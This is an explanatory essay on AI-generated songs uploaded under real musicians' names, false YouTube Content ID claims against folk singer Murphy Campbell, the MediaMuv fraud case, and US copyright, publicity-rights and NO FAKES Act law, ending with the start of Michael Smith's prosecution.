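In AFP's *Easiest scam in the world* (2025), the Australian musician Paul Bender, who found four "bizarrely bad" AI songs on his band's profiles in 2025, described how a release gets onto an artist's page: "You just say: 'Yes that's me'". Services mostly take the distributor's word for it, so honest mistakes and impersonation reach them in the same way and are easy to confuse.

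In July 2025 the English folk singer Emily Portman heard from a fan who liked her new album, *Orca*, though she hadn't released a new album. The ten songs had titles close to ones she might have chosen, such as "Sprig of Thyme", and the voice sang in a folk style similar to hers. The credits listed Portman as performer, writer and copyright holder. A few days later a second album appeared on her pages, with 20 instrumental tracks that sounded less like her.

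Spotify told the BBC that the albums belonged to another artist of the same name and had gone to the wrong profile. In the BBC's *Fans loved her new album. The thing was, she hadn't released one*, Portman replies that Spotify does have another Emily Portman, but the albums sounded nothing like that artist and never appeared on her page. Portman's objection seems right to me, because a misdirected album should eventually reach its real owner, and a namesake would be unlikely to choose such fitting titles by accident.

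Genuine mix-ups also happen, sometimes to the same people. The jazz pianist Jason Moran, who doesn't put his music on Spotify, learned in March 2026 that a profile there under his name had a new indie pop record, *For You*, with no piano on it. Spotify removed it within 72 hours of verifying his identity. Days later, an album by Schntzl, a real Belgian band, appeared on the same profile, according to The Guardian's *It has your name on it, but I don’t think it’s you* (2026). A service can't tell these cases apart only by checking whether the music sounds like Moran's.

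### Why small and dead artists are targets

No song on *Orca* had more than 2,000 plays on Spotify, so the BBC estimated that none earned more than $6 and the whole album at most $60. Songs below Spotify's 1,000-play threshold would have earned nothing from the recording pool.

Someone would have to do this to many artists to make real money, and there are signs that people do. In 2025, fake songs appeared under the names of Josh Kaufman, Jeff Tweedy, Father John Misty, Iron & Wine and other Americana and folk-rock musicians, all with the same style of AI artwork. Many credited the same songwriter, Zyan Maliq Mahardika, who was also credited on imitations of Christian and metalcore acts. Ormella, a British folk singer with 83,000 monthly listeners, found an AI song on her profile in January 2026, the same month as Campbell. She told Chow that the same recording was on another singer's page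 under a different title.

A real artist's name attracts human listeners, which Smith's invented artists could not do. Spotify announced the fake song to Ormella's fans as a new release, and it got about 1,000 plays on its first day. These plays came from real people who like her music, so they would look normal to a system that searches for bots. An impersonator can also add bots.

Portman suspects that scammers choose independent artists because they have less protection, and Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at Midia Research, told the BBC much the same. Stars have more fans, but they also have companies that look out for imitations. By March 2026 Sony Music had requested the removal of over 135,000 AI tracks that imitated its musicians, according to Chow. An artist like Campbell has enough listeners to earn a scammer a few dollars, but has to notice and report the fakes herself. Portman and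 Bender found that this took between 24 hours and eight weeks, depending on the platform.

Many of the targets had also stopped releasing music or had music missing from the services. Luke Temple's band Here We Go Magic hadn't released anything since 2015 when an AI song appeared under its name. "Who's to say we're even checking or paying attention", he said in Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). After the Australian band King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify, an imitator called King Lizard Wizard uploaded songs with identical titles. Campbell was active, but these songs of hers weren't on Spotify, so a fan searching for her "Four Marys" there would have found only the fake.

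Traditional songs also suit an impersonator because nobody owns the compositions, so no songwriter or publisher can object to an unlicensed version or claim a share of the royalties. This may have been part of the appeal of Campbell's repertoire, but it's hard to say without knowing who uploaded the covers.

Someone else has to check the streaming pages of artists who have died. The country singer Blaze Foley died in 1989, but in July 2025 his official Spotify page listed a new song, "Together", with an AI-generated picture of a man who looked nothing like him. Craig McDonald, whose label manages the page, said in 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* that any Foley fan would instantly know the song wasn't his. TechRadar's *Spotify had to pull an AI-generated song* reports that the song came through SoundOn, TikTok's distribution service,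 and that Spotify removed it after fans and the label complained.

Moran asked how John Coltrane or Billie Holiday could confirm that a newly discovered 1952 concert was fake. Spotify answered that an estate with an account could use its new approval tool, and that the company would rely on its own detection for everyone else. In late August 2026, *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that AI music was still appearing on the profiles of many jazz artists.

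## Copyright claims on Campbell's own videos, March and April 2026

Two months after AI covers that Campbell hadn't made appeared under her name, a stranger claimed copyright on the music in her own YouTube videos, and she began losing the advertising revenue from them.

### The claims and their release

On 25 March 2026, Rolling Stone published an article about Campbell's AI imitators. The same day, according to Music Business Worldwide, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a distributor owned by the music company gamma. The videos never became public, and O'Brien couldn't establish whether anyone besides the uploader had seen them, but they were still the basis for ownership claims on several of Campbell's videos.

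YouTube notified Campbell that she was "now sharing revenues" on her video of "Darling Corey" with whoever owned the music in it. That song and the others involved are in the public domain. In a video for her followers, quoted by Rude Vulture, Campbell complained that Vydia was making money from videos of her playing her own banjo in her own backyard.

Her complaint spread quickly, and Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, was defending the company on LinkedIn by 3 April. By 4 April, when O'Brien's article came out, Vydia had released the claims and banned the user, so the claims lasted ten days at most. LaManna told O'Brien that Vydia had evacuated its offices because of death threats. YouTube declined to comment for the article, but Campbell told her followers that it had contacted her and been supportive.

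### How a reference file becomes a claim

Content ID compares users' uploads with a database of reference files that rights holders supply. YouTube gives few organisations direct access. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of an audit of the system, cites YouTube's figures for 2025, when 7,626 organisations had access and 4,454 used it. Independent musicians mostly reach Content ID through a distributor or another intermediary, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue. "Murphy Rider" therefore needed only an account with Vydia, not approval from YouTube.

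The rules would have excluded these claims if anyone had enforced them. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires claimants to hold exclusive rights to everything in a reference file, and bars public-domain compositions and sound-alike recordings. Some distributors are stricter, such as Identity Music, which doesn't accept AI-generated tracks or live recordings for Content ID. But the claimant supplies the ownership information along with the file, and the matching software can't verify it from the audio.

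To find matches, the software computes an audio fingerprint, a compact code that stands for the recording. In one common method (not necessarily YouTube's), it cuts the sound into short slices, finds the strongest frequencies in each, and stores pairs of these peaks with the time between them. One pair might be a peak at 294 Hz followed 0.48 seconds later by one at 440 Hz. When someone uploads a video, the software computes the video's pairs and looks for a reference file with many of the same pairs in the same order. Background noise or compression destroys some pairs but usually leaves enough for a match. If Campbell played the same tune again, however, the gap in that example pair might be 0.52 seconds, and most other gaps would change too.

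This method recognises a particular performance, so it doesn't help a songwriter when someone else performs their song. If the software finds no matching recording, a second Content ID method, which Arnórsson and colleagues call Melody ID, compares the upload's melody with those in the reference files. Making Music's *YouTube content claims*, a guide for amateur music groups, warns that the system tolerates embellishments and small changes in rhythm and pitch.

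### What a claim does to the revenue

The claimant chooses in advance what happens to matching videos. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim can block a video, track its viewing figures, or run ads on it, with the revenue going to the claimant and sometimes shared with the uploader. Claimants choose to run ads in more than 90% of cases, so a false claim usually leaves the video up but gives the claimant some or all of its ad revenue.

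How much ad revenue a creator loses depends on the type of claim. Creators normally get 55% of the ad revenue from a long video. Under YouTube's *Rights clearance adjustments*, the creator's share goes to whoever claims the content through Content ID. If a claimed video earned $100 in ad revenue, Campbell would get nothing instead of $55.

According to the notice about "Darling Corey", Campbell was sharing revenue, which suggests a milder arrangement. YouTube has at least two of these. *Monetizing eligible cover videos* describes one that lets a performer keep part of the income from a cover after the song's publisher claims the composition. *Share revenue using Creator Music* describes another, for videos that use certain commercial tracks. In its example with one such track, the creator keeps $25 of $100 in total revenue.

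But Campbell said she was "no longer making money on YouTube". She may have been speaking loosely, or the claims on her other videos may have diverted all the revenue. The coverage gives no amounts.

### Who decides a dispute

A creator who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or ask YouTube to remove the video. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires. YouTube says it leaves the decision to the claimant because it can't determine who owns what.

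If the claimant reinstates the claim, the creator may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. To keep the claim alive at this stage, the claimant must file a formal copyright removal request. A valid request takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the creator's channel. The creator can respond with a counter notification, after which the claimant has to file a lawsuit to keep the video offline. (Creators can skip the first round only when a claim blocks the video, which Campbell's claims apparently didn't.)

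Campbell saw little point in disputing the claims. "Do you think Vydia is going to listen to me?" she asked in her video. Vydia would indeed have judged her dispute, at least at first. But a false claimant is in a weak position if the creator persists, because it eventually has to go to court to keep the video down. YouTube also holds the video's revenue during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins. The main difficulty is that a musician has to risk a strike on her channel to take a dispute as far as court.

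The news site TorrentFreak reports that YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, users disputed 0.51% of claims, and 67% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. That comes to about 12.8 million disputes, of which uploaders won about 8.6 million.

"Won" may be too strong a word, because YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a dispute also counts in the uploader's favour when the claimant lets the 30 days run out. In a small study by Berkowitz (2023), which Arnórsson and colleagues cite, claimants gave up 8 of 29 disputed claims and let the other 21 expire. So a successful dispute may often take the full month. The claims against Campbell were gone in a third of that time, probably because so many people had seen her video.

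### Does a match have to be exact?

Campbell believed that the AI covers and the claims were part of the same scheme, and said that Vydia was taking the revenue from her videos "over AI-generated music". LaManna replied that AI had nothing to do with the claims. He wrote that a reference file has to match exactly, so Campbell could be right only if someone had used AI to make a perfect replica of an existing recording. He thought it more likely that people had noticed her recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases and "exploited the system to file the song first".

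LaManna is mostly right about claims on sound recordings. FUGA, another distributor, also says in its *YouTube Claiming Terminology Glossary* that these claims need an exact match to the reference file. But "exact" must mean the same performance, since the system is supposed to catch copies with reduced sound quality. Based on Google engineers' 2007 tests of a similar system, Arnórsson and colleagues estimate that such software recognises about 90% of recordings from degraded audio or ten-second snippets and 99.7% from full tracks.

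The match doesn't have to cover the whole recording. YouTube's *Best practices for references* says claimants can decide what length or percentage of a video must match before they claim it. An AI cover might therefore have matched Campbell's video as a recording if someone had replaced only her voice and kept the original sound of her banjo. If a song generator had recreated the banjo too, the result would have been a new performance, which shouldn't match.

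Melody matching is a bigger problem for LaManna's argument that an AI version "won't create a claim." An AI cover that kept Campbell's tune could match her video by melody, and so could anyone else's recording of "Darling Corey" if it was close enough, so his statement is wrong as a general rule. It would be right if Vydia had registered only the recordings, because melody matches lead to claims on compositions. LaManna doesn't seem to have said which rights "Murphy Rider" asserted.

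The audit by Arnórsson and colleagues seems at first to undermine even the narrower version of his argument. In late 2023, the researchers uploaded 790 private videos containing classical recordings that nobody should have been able to claim, because the compositions were in the public domain and the recordings had Creative Commons licences, which YouTube excludes from Content ID. The videos received 417 claims, 295 on recordings and 122 on compositions. About 93% of the claims identified the right piece, but all of them pointed to the wrong recording. A 1960s performance of a Bach suite, for instance, might be identified as a 2010 recording by someone else.

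One explanation is that the software confuses different performances of the same piece. That would contradict LaManna, although the software might confuse folk performances less often, since two banjo players have more freedom than two cellists playing Bach from the same score. The other explanation is that somebody copied the old recording and registered it under a new performer's name. The recording would then match exactly but carry a false label, which is what LaManna thinks happened to Campbell. The researchers could see the labels but not the reference files, so they can't always tell which explanation is correct.

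LaManna also argued that "you cannot copyright AI". This is irrelevant because Content ID doesn't test whether a reference file qualifies for copyright, and someone willing to claim a stranger's banjo videos would probably be willing to register an AI track too.

### Copied recordings or AI covers

The evidence favours LaManna's account of how the claims worked. The simplest way to claim several of Campbell's videos is to download them and submit the audio as one's own. This takes no AI, produces strong matches, and works without claiming to have written "In the Pines". An AI cover would have been less reliable.

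This is still a guess about files that nobody outside Vydia and YouTube is known to have examined. LaManna wrote only that it was "likely", though his company was in a good position to find out. To help test it, Vydia could compare the submitted audio with Campbell's videos, or Campbell could look up the type of claim. Arnórsson and colleagues could see whether each claim on their uploads concerned a recording or a composition, so the same information was presumably available in her account. A composition claim would make her explanation more plausible. The notice about shared revenue slightly suggests a composition claim, because YouTube has a revenue-sharing programme specifically for covers, but it could equally refer to a recording.

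LaManna's claim that the two incidents were separate is harder to support. Vydia can tell from its records that it never distributed the covers, but not whether the person who released them through another distributor later signed up as "Murphy Rider". That person would already have known Campbell's videos well and may have had copies of them. On the other hand, the claims began on the day of the Rolling Stone article, which could have attracted someone new. That person would have had to act within hours, but downloading and re-uploading a few videos doesn't take long. It is unknown who made the claims or whether the same person made the covers.

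The audit does support LaManna's point about gaps in the database. The researchers also uploaded excerpts from 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings. Content ID flagged about 90% of those from major labels but only around half of the rest. When it flagged a recording, it nearly always identified it correctly, so the researchers attribute most of the misses to incomplete coverage, including reference files that nobody had supplied. These gaps leave many unregistered recordings that a false claimant could register.

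LaManna remarked that Campbell's music was "ironically" still missing from the databases on 3 April. Registering it is harder than he makes it sound, because she would probably need an intermediary, which might take part of her income, and a distributor with Identity Music's rules might reject a live performance filmed in a backyard. Without a reference file of her own, she risked someone else submitting one first.

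### What Vydia's error rate leaves out

LaManna told O'Brien that Vydia had filed more than 6 million Content ID claims and that 0.02% of them had turned out to be invalid, a rate he called "amazing" by industry standards. The calculation is:

6,000,000 × 0.0002 = 1,200 invalid claims

Vydia's rate looks low next to YouTube's. If users dispute 0.51% of all claims and win 67% of those disputes, then about 0.34% of claims end in the uploader's favour, 17 times Vydia's figure. But the two may not be comparable. LaManna didn't say what period his figure covers or who decided that a claim was invalid. If Vydia leaves out claims that it simply let expire, its figure omits what may be the most common way for a dispute to end. YouTube's figure overcounts invalid claims, since it includes some valid ones that the owner didn't bother to defend.

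Both figures also depend on somebody objecting. An invalid claim that nobody contests looks just like a valid one, so the true number is:

invalid claims = invalid claims found ÷ share of invalid claims that come to light

Nobody knows this share for Vydia. If it were one in ten, there would be 12,000 invalid claims, or 0.2% of the total, and if it were one in a hundred, there would be 120,000, or 2%. A low share is quite possible because many videos earn too little to be worth a dispute, and people who don't know copyright law may assume that an official notice is correct. YouTube warns that abusing the dispute process can lead to penalties, which may discourage some people with good cases. The digital-rights group EFF raised similar doubts in 2021, when YouTube pointed out that users had disputed fewer than 1% of 772 million claims in half a year.

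The audit avoids this problem because the researchers knew in advance which of their uploads were free to use. Content ID flagged 359 of the 790 classical videos, or 45%. That rate can't be applied to all claims, since most presumably concern music that does belong to someone. But it suggests that the errors are concentrated in old music like Campbell's, where many people record the same pieces and no living composer objects to a false claim.

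It is less clear how many of these errors are deliberate. In *Out of Tune?*, an earlier summary of the audit, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert say that copyright trolls drive the 45% rate. The evidence in the 2026 draft is more mixed. One claimant, whose behaviour the researchers consider consistent with false ownership claims, appears in 81 of the 417 claims, about a fifth. But the claimants also include the major labels, whose claims seem to come mainly from mismatched recordings.

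Even if Vydia's rate is accurate, it is a poor measure of the risk that a customer will deliberately abuse the system. A distributor with millions of routine claims for real labels can have an excellent average and still let in a new user who claims a stranger's videos. A better test of Vydia's checks would be how many of its new users made false claims and how long the company took to notice. In Campbell's case, the claims went through, and Vydia withdrew them only after Campbell complained.

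### The MediaMuv case

False Content ID claims were a lucrative crime before AI covers became common. In late 2021, US prosecutors charged Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez over their company, MediaMuv, which had claimed royalties on other people's music for almost four years. According to the Department of Justice (2023), the two men falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million.

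Like "Murphy Rider", MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID. Billboard's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube?* (2022) describes how it worked through AdRev, a rights-management company that YouTube trusted. Billboard's sources said similar schemes were well known among digital rights managers, though few were this brazen. The indictment had 30 counts, including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, according to TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*.

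Both men pleaded guilty. Teran got 70 months in prison and Batista 46, although TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* describes Teran as the number two. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution and that the court ordered the pair to pay $3.3 million in restitution. That is about 14% of what they had taken.

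The MediaMuv case makes LaManna's explanation more believable, since it shows that people can make millions from false ownership claims through an intermediary without any AI. But it also casts some doubt on the error rate he gave. MediaMuv's claims brought in money for years, so a count of only the claims found invalid during that time would have missed most of the fraud.

Such claims can last partly because YouTube notifies the uploader, who may not be the musician. A fan who posts a favourite song expects somebody to claim it and has no reason to care who. Campbell found out because she had uploaded the videos herself. If the files from "Murphy Rider" also matched clips of her playing on other people's channels, YouTube would have notified those people instead.

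## The Premier Guitar column of June 2026 and the law on its demands

"Ghost in the Machine", the June 2026 column that set Smith's and Campbell's stories side by side, appeared in *Last Call*, an opinion series in Premier Guitar. Its author is probably John Bohlinger, a Nashville multi-instrumentalist, since the series ran under his name when the magazine published *Is Music Telepathy Real?* (2025).

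The columnist argues that AI is taking from musicians instead of serving them. AI was supposed to spare musicians drudgery, supporting them as a good amplifier strengthens a player's voice without replacing it. Instead, Smith used it to siphon off royalties, and someone else used it to take over a folk singer's identity. The columnist admits that the music business has always had scams but calls the new kind "industrialized, scalable, and soulless".

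### The column and the record

The columnist gets the outline of Smith's case right, including the guilty plea and the forfeiture of more than $8 million, but describes him as a legitimate producer until he discovered AI and started generating songs with it. In fact, Smith was already running bots in 2017, about a year before his first AI songs, and he got those songs from a supplier.

The account of Campbell's case is less reliable. The columnist writes that an uploader used Vydia to distribute the AI covers, but doesn't mention that Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, had denied this, as Music Business Worldwide had already reported.

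The columnist also writes that the claims on Campbell's videos asserted that the AI versions "owned the sound first". LaManna disputes this too. He thinks somebody registered Campbell's own recordings, and the evidence mostly supports him. The column also states as fact that Campbell's voice was cloned from her videos, although Campbell only inferred this.

These errors merge two incidents, which may be the work of different people, into one story about a machine that copies an artist and then claims to be the original. A new rule about AI would not address a person who downloads a video and registers the audio as their own.

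The general argument is also too broad. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech because of health problems. His recording "Where That Came From" features an AI clone of his voice. The technology helped Travis and, unlike Campbell, he agreed to its use.

### Consent for training

The columnist's first demand is for explicit permission and fair pay whenever anyone uses a voice, performance or likeness in AI training. US law has no general rule requiring this. Copying recordings to train a model may infringe copyright, or it may be fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case, based on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

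In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training AI on books was fair use in the cases before them, but both rulings had limits. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* refused to excuse the company's library of pirated books, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* said that authors with better evidence of market harm might win. Musicians have also brought suits. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes a class action that independent artists filed against Suno that same month over the alleged scraping of their work.

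Some rights holders now get paid without a new law, under agreements such as Suno's with Warner and BMG. But Warner and BMG control large catalogues, and a singer who films herself in her backyard can't negotiate on the same terms.

A rule requiring consent for training probably wouldn't have prevented the covers. If someone uploaded Campbell's video to a song generator, the model could rework it without having trained on her music. Voice-conversion software has to learn a particular voice, so the rule would apply to it, but someone who releases music under another person's name is unlikely to ask for that person's consent.

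Smith's supplier would have had to pay for its training music, if it wasn't already, and this might have made his songs more expensive. But a company that produces instrumental filler could commission or license a modest collection to train on, and Smith had plenty of money to spend on songs.

### Why an imitation may infringe nothing

Campbell's main difficulty in copyright law is section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. It gives the owner of a sound recording control over copies and adaptations of "the actual sounds fixed in the recording". Anyone may make a new recording that consists entirely of other sounds, even if it closely imitates the old one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) explains that Congress wanted to make clear that mere imitation isn't infringement.

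Most songwriters could sue over the composition instead, as Benedict Cork could when a stranger completed his song. With a ballad like "The Four Marys", Campbell could sue only over anything original in her arrangement, and she would have to show that the cover used what she had added and not just the old tune.

The strength of her case therefore depends on how the uploader made the covers:

- If the uploader replaced her voice but kept the sound of her banjo, the track contains her actual recording and probably infringes her copyright.
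- If a generator followed her recording but produced every sound anew, the finished track may be a lawful imitation. The uploader would still have copied her recording to feed it into the generator, and she could sue over that copy.
- If the uploader typed in the old words and described a young woman with a banjo, nobody copied her recording at all.

The most likely explanation is that a generator kept Campbell's melody and invented a new singer. This is also the case whose legal outcome is hardest to predict. Campbell could argue that a track computed from her recording isn't an "independent" recording of other sounds, as section 114(b) requires. The uploader would reply that the track contains none of her sounds. *Fake Drake* (2025), a law review article on copyright suits over AI music, notes the lack of direct precedent and predicts outcomes by analogy with older cases.

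Suing might not be worthwhile for Campbell, even if she won. She would first have to register her copyright. If she registered too late to claim the Copyright Act's fixed damages, she could recover only her losses and the uploader's profits. If the covers earned as little as Emily Portman's fake album, those earnings wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

### Rights in a voice and a name

Copyright doesn't protect a voice itself, so singers rely mostly on state law, especially the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. The best-known case about singing is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Bette Midler had declined to sing in a car commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Ford had a licence for the song, but a federal appeals court allowed Midler to sue under California law, holding that a company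 may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992.

Like Campbell, Midler had no rights in the song and couldn't complain that anyone had copied her recording. But Midler was famous, and the imitation was good enough to fool people who knew her singing. Campbell is known mainly to folk music fans, and the covers may not have sounded much like her. According to Complete Music Update (2024), the Copyright Office found that some states protect only distinct and well-known voices, while others don't protect voices at all.

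Section 114(b) might also override state laws against imitating a voice. The appeals court in California rejected this argument in both the Midler and the Waits cases. A federal court in Michigan accepted a similar argument in 2008, in a suit by the band The Romantics over the use of its "distinctive sound" in a video game. Parts of New York's and Louisiana's likeness laws avoid the problem by exempting recordings that merely imitate a voice. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks section 114(b) doesn't override state laws against imitating a voice, since a voice isn't a work of authorship, and has asked Congress to say so explicitly.

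Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act goes further. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and covers simulations as well as real recordings. If the AI covers were recognisable as Campbell's voice, the Act would fit her case better than the California decisions do. But she is from North Carolina, and a court would have to decide whether releasing the covers to listeners in Tennessee was enough for the Act to apply.

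North Carolina has relied on its courts instead of a statute like Tennessee's. In *Flake v. Greensboro News Company* (1938), the state's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue when her photograph appeared in an advertisement without her permission. It is unclear how far a court would extend that ruling to a synthetic voice.

Campbell's strongest claim is probably about her name. The uploader used it to sell music, which resembles the wrong in *Flake*. Federal trademark law also prohibits passing off one's own goods as someone else's when this is likely to confuse buyers. Campbell would have to show that listeners associate the name with her, but the uploader presumably chose it because they do. She wouldn't have to prove that the covers used AI or that they sounded like her.

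So the most harmful part of what happened to Campbell on Spotify was probably already illegal, but nobody has publicly identified the person to sue. None of these rights would have stopped Smith, because "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible" were not real people.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give everyone in the United States a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the version of 20 May 2026 as the fourth in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). It was placed on the Senate calendar on 24 June, which BillTrack50 still listed as the latest action in late August. There is no sign that it had become law by December.

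The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a digital replica narrowly. It must be computer-generated, "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. Covers as crude as the ones Campbell described might not qualify. The bill doesn't protect names, so putting her name on a track wouldn't by itself make it a replica of her.

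ArcaMax reports that the committee also adopted an amendment limiting liability when a replica resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. Someone who had imitated an obscure singer would naturally use this defence. In Campbell's case, the choice of songs and the name would make coincidence hard to believe.

If the covers did qualify, the bill would make an individual who released them owe her at least $5,000 per track, or $10,000 for "The Four Marys" and "Cuba" together. If she won, the court would also make the defendant pay her lawyer. That would make a lawsuit over a few dollars of royalties worth bringing. She could also send a notice demanding the tracks' removal. A service that moved a track to another Murphy Campbell page instead of removing it would still be making the replica available.

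The bill would also let her ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader. The subpoena might be worth more to her than the damages, but it applies only to providers of an "online service". It isn't clear that a distributor, the company most likely to know where the royalties went, would count as one.

The new liability would apply only to conduct after the law passed, so Campbell couldn't use it for what happened in January 2026. It would also do little for artists who died long ago. The right lasts for ten years after death, with renewals for up to 70 years if the heirs keep using the voice or likeness. On a plain reading, Blaze Foley's right would have expired in 1999.

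The bill would also override state laws on digital replicas in music and other expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee could keep the ELVIS Act, but North Carolina couldn't pass its own version for music. The Copyright Office had recommended that Congress set a minimum standard and leave states free to offer more protection.

### The case against broader likeness rights

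EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) opposes the bill as another layer of internet censorship added to the existing takedown systems. EFF says the bill would create a broad property right in a person's look, voice and general style, and would cover speech that the First Amendment protects.

EFF is wrong about style, at least under the bill's definition, which requires a realistic replica of an identifiable person. The bill would allow an AI song with banjo playing like Campbell's if the singer didn't sound like her. The Copyright Office also advised against protecting artistic style. The bill doesn't restrict human imitation either, since a replica must be computer-generated. This matters in folk music, where singers have long learned ballads by copying one another. Tennessee's law, which covers any simulation of a voice, is riskier for tribute singers.

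The worry about parody is more serious. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office answers critics in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) by pointing to the bill's First Amendment exclusions, which cover parody, satire, criticism and news, among other things, and to its procedure for contesting a removal. But a court might not consider the exclusions until months after a platform had decided whether to take the song down.

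A platform would have good reason to remove a parody before checking whether it is lawful. Removing a lawful parody loses it one song out of millions, but if it leaves up a song that turns out to be an unauthorised replica, it could owe $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 if it hasn't made a good-faith effort to comply.

Contesting a removal would also be harder than requesting one, and many hobbyists would give up. The person who complains can sign electronically, but under the bill as introduced, the person who posted the song must sign on paper before a notary and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the song, by which time a topical joke may be stale.

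Supporters can reply that the bill punishes dishonest complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a lawful song as an unauthorised replica would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty would deter a record company with assets to lose, but it would be less of a deterrent to someone like "Murphy Rider", who used a false name.

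Part of the disagreement is about what makes a voice clone wrong. If the problem is deception, a song clearly labelled as an AI imitation is fairly harmless. But under the bill such a label is no defence, because the voice is the singer's property whether or not anyone is fooled. A property right makes more sense for a star who could face competition from thousands of labelled songs in her cloned voice. Campbell complained that listeners would think the covers were hers, and a law against that kind of deception wouldn't have to restrict honest imitation.

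The critics have some support in Congress, though no committee member voted against the bill. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about the First Amendment, and that Senator Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burden on platforms. According to Donaldson, senators agreed to keep working on the bill with its sponsors.

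### Who owns an AI song

The columnist also wants copyright rules that put human creators first and stop generated content from "claiming ownership over its sources". Copyright law already does most of this. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that material can't be copyrighted if it is purely AI-generated or if a person had too little creative control over it. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

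People can still own the parts they make themselves. By 2025 the Copyright Office had registered more than a thousand works for applicants who disclosed AI-generated material and excluded it from their claims. Telisha Jones, for example, writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet and has Suno generate the music, according to D.C. Bar. She can own those lyrics even if nobody owns the music.

An AI cover of Campbell's "Darling Corey" therefore probably has no copyright. If its maker had added enough to qualify for one, the copyright would cover only those additions and give the maker no rights in Campbell's earlier recording. The false claims succeeded for a time because Content ID acts on what a claimant asserts, and a clearer rule about ownership wouldn't change that.

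Smith's case shows the same gap between the rule and its enforcement. The MLC paid him songwriting royalties until it confronted him in 2023, despite the requirement of a human author. His larger income from recordings came through distributors under contracts, and there's no indication that anyone involved checked for a human author.

### False claims and section 512(f)

Section 512(f) of the Copyright Act makes people pay damages for knowingly false takedown notices. It seems aimed at someone like "Murphy Rider", but it probably doesn't cover an ordinary Content ID claim.

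The wording creates two obstacles. The false statement must be made "under this section", meaning in the formal notices that section 512 sets out, but Content ID is YouTube's own private system. The victim's loss must also result from the service removing or disabling access to the material, but Campbell's videos stayed online while the claims redirected the money.

The law would matter only if a dispute led to a formal request to remove the video. A careful fraudster can keep the revenue from everyone who doesn't object and drop the claim whenever someone persists. Prosecutors can still bring wire fraud charges, as they did against the men behind MediaMuv, but they are unlikely to do so over a few days of one singer's advertising income.

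The NO FAKES Act wouldn't fill this gap, because its penalty for false notices covers only notices about digital replicas. Congress could instead extend section 512(f) to claims that divert revenue. Campbell's actual losses were probably small, so the law would need to set a fixed minimum for damages to be useful to her.

The minimum would have to apply only to deliberate falsehoods. Otherwise, at the NO FAKES Act's figure of $25,000 each, Vydia would owe $30 million for the roughly 1,200 invalid claims implied by LaManna's error rate, even though many may have been honest mistakes by its customers or errors in the matching software.

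### Accountability for platforms and distributors

The columnist also wants companies to verify uploads, stop rewarding bot farms and reverse false claims. This demand fits the two cases better than those about training and copyright. Smith was already committing wire fraud, and Campbell's impersonator was probably breaking the law too, but both depended on distributors accepting their music.

The NO FAKES Act would cover distributors, the companies that supply recordings to streaming services, but they would be liable only if they knew that a track was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. A distributor that removed the track promptly once it knew would owe nothing. The bill would therefore give distributors a reason to answer complaints quickly, but little reason to check songs before release.

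## The prosecution and sentencing of Michael Smith, 2024 to October 2026

Prosecutors charged Michael Smith under existing laws, mainly the 1952 wire fraud statute, rather than a new law about AI. A grand jury in the Southern District of New York, the federal district that includes Manhattan, indicted him for wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. Agents arrested him in September 2024. According to the blog of RouteNote, a music distributor, he first pleaded not guilty and was released on $500,000 bail.

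Each of the three counts carried up to 20 years in prison, so Smith could have received 60 years if a judge had imposed the maximum sentences consecutively. The heise online article *AI streaming fraud* wrongly describes this total as the prosecution's demand.

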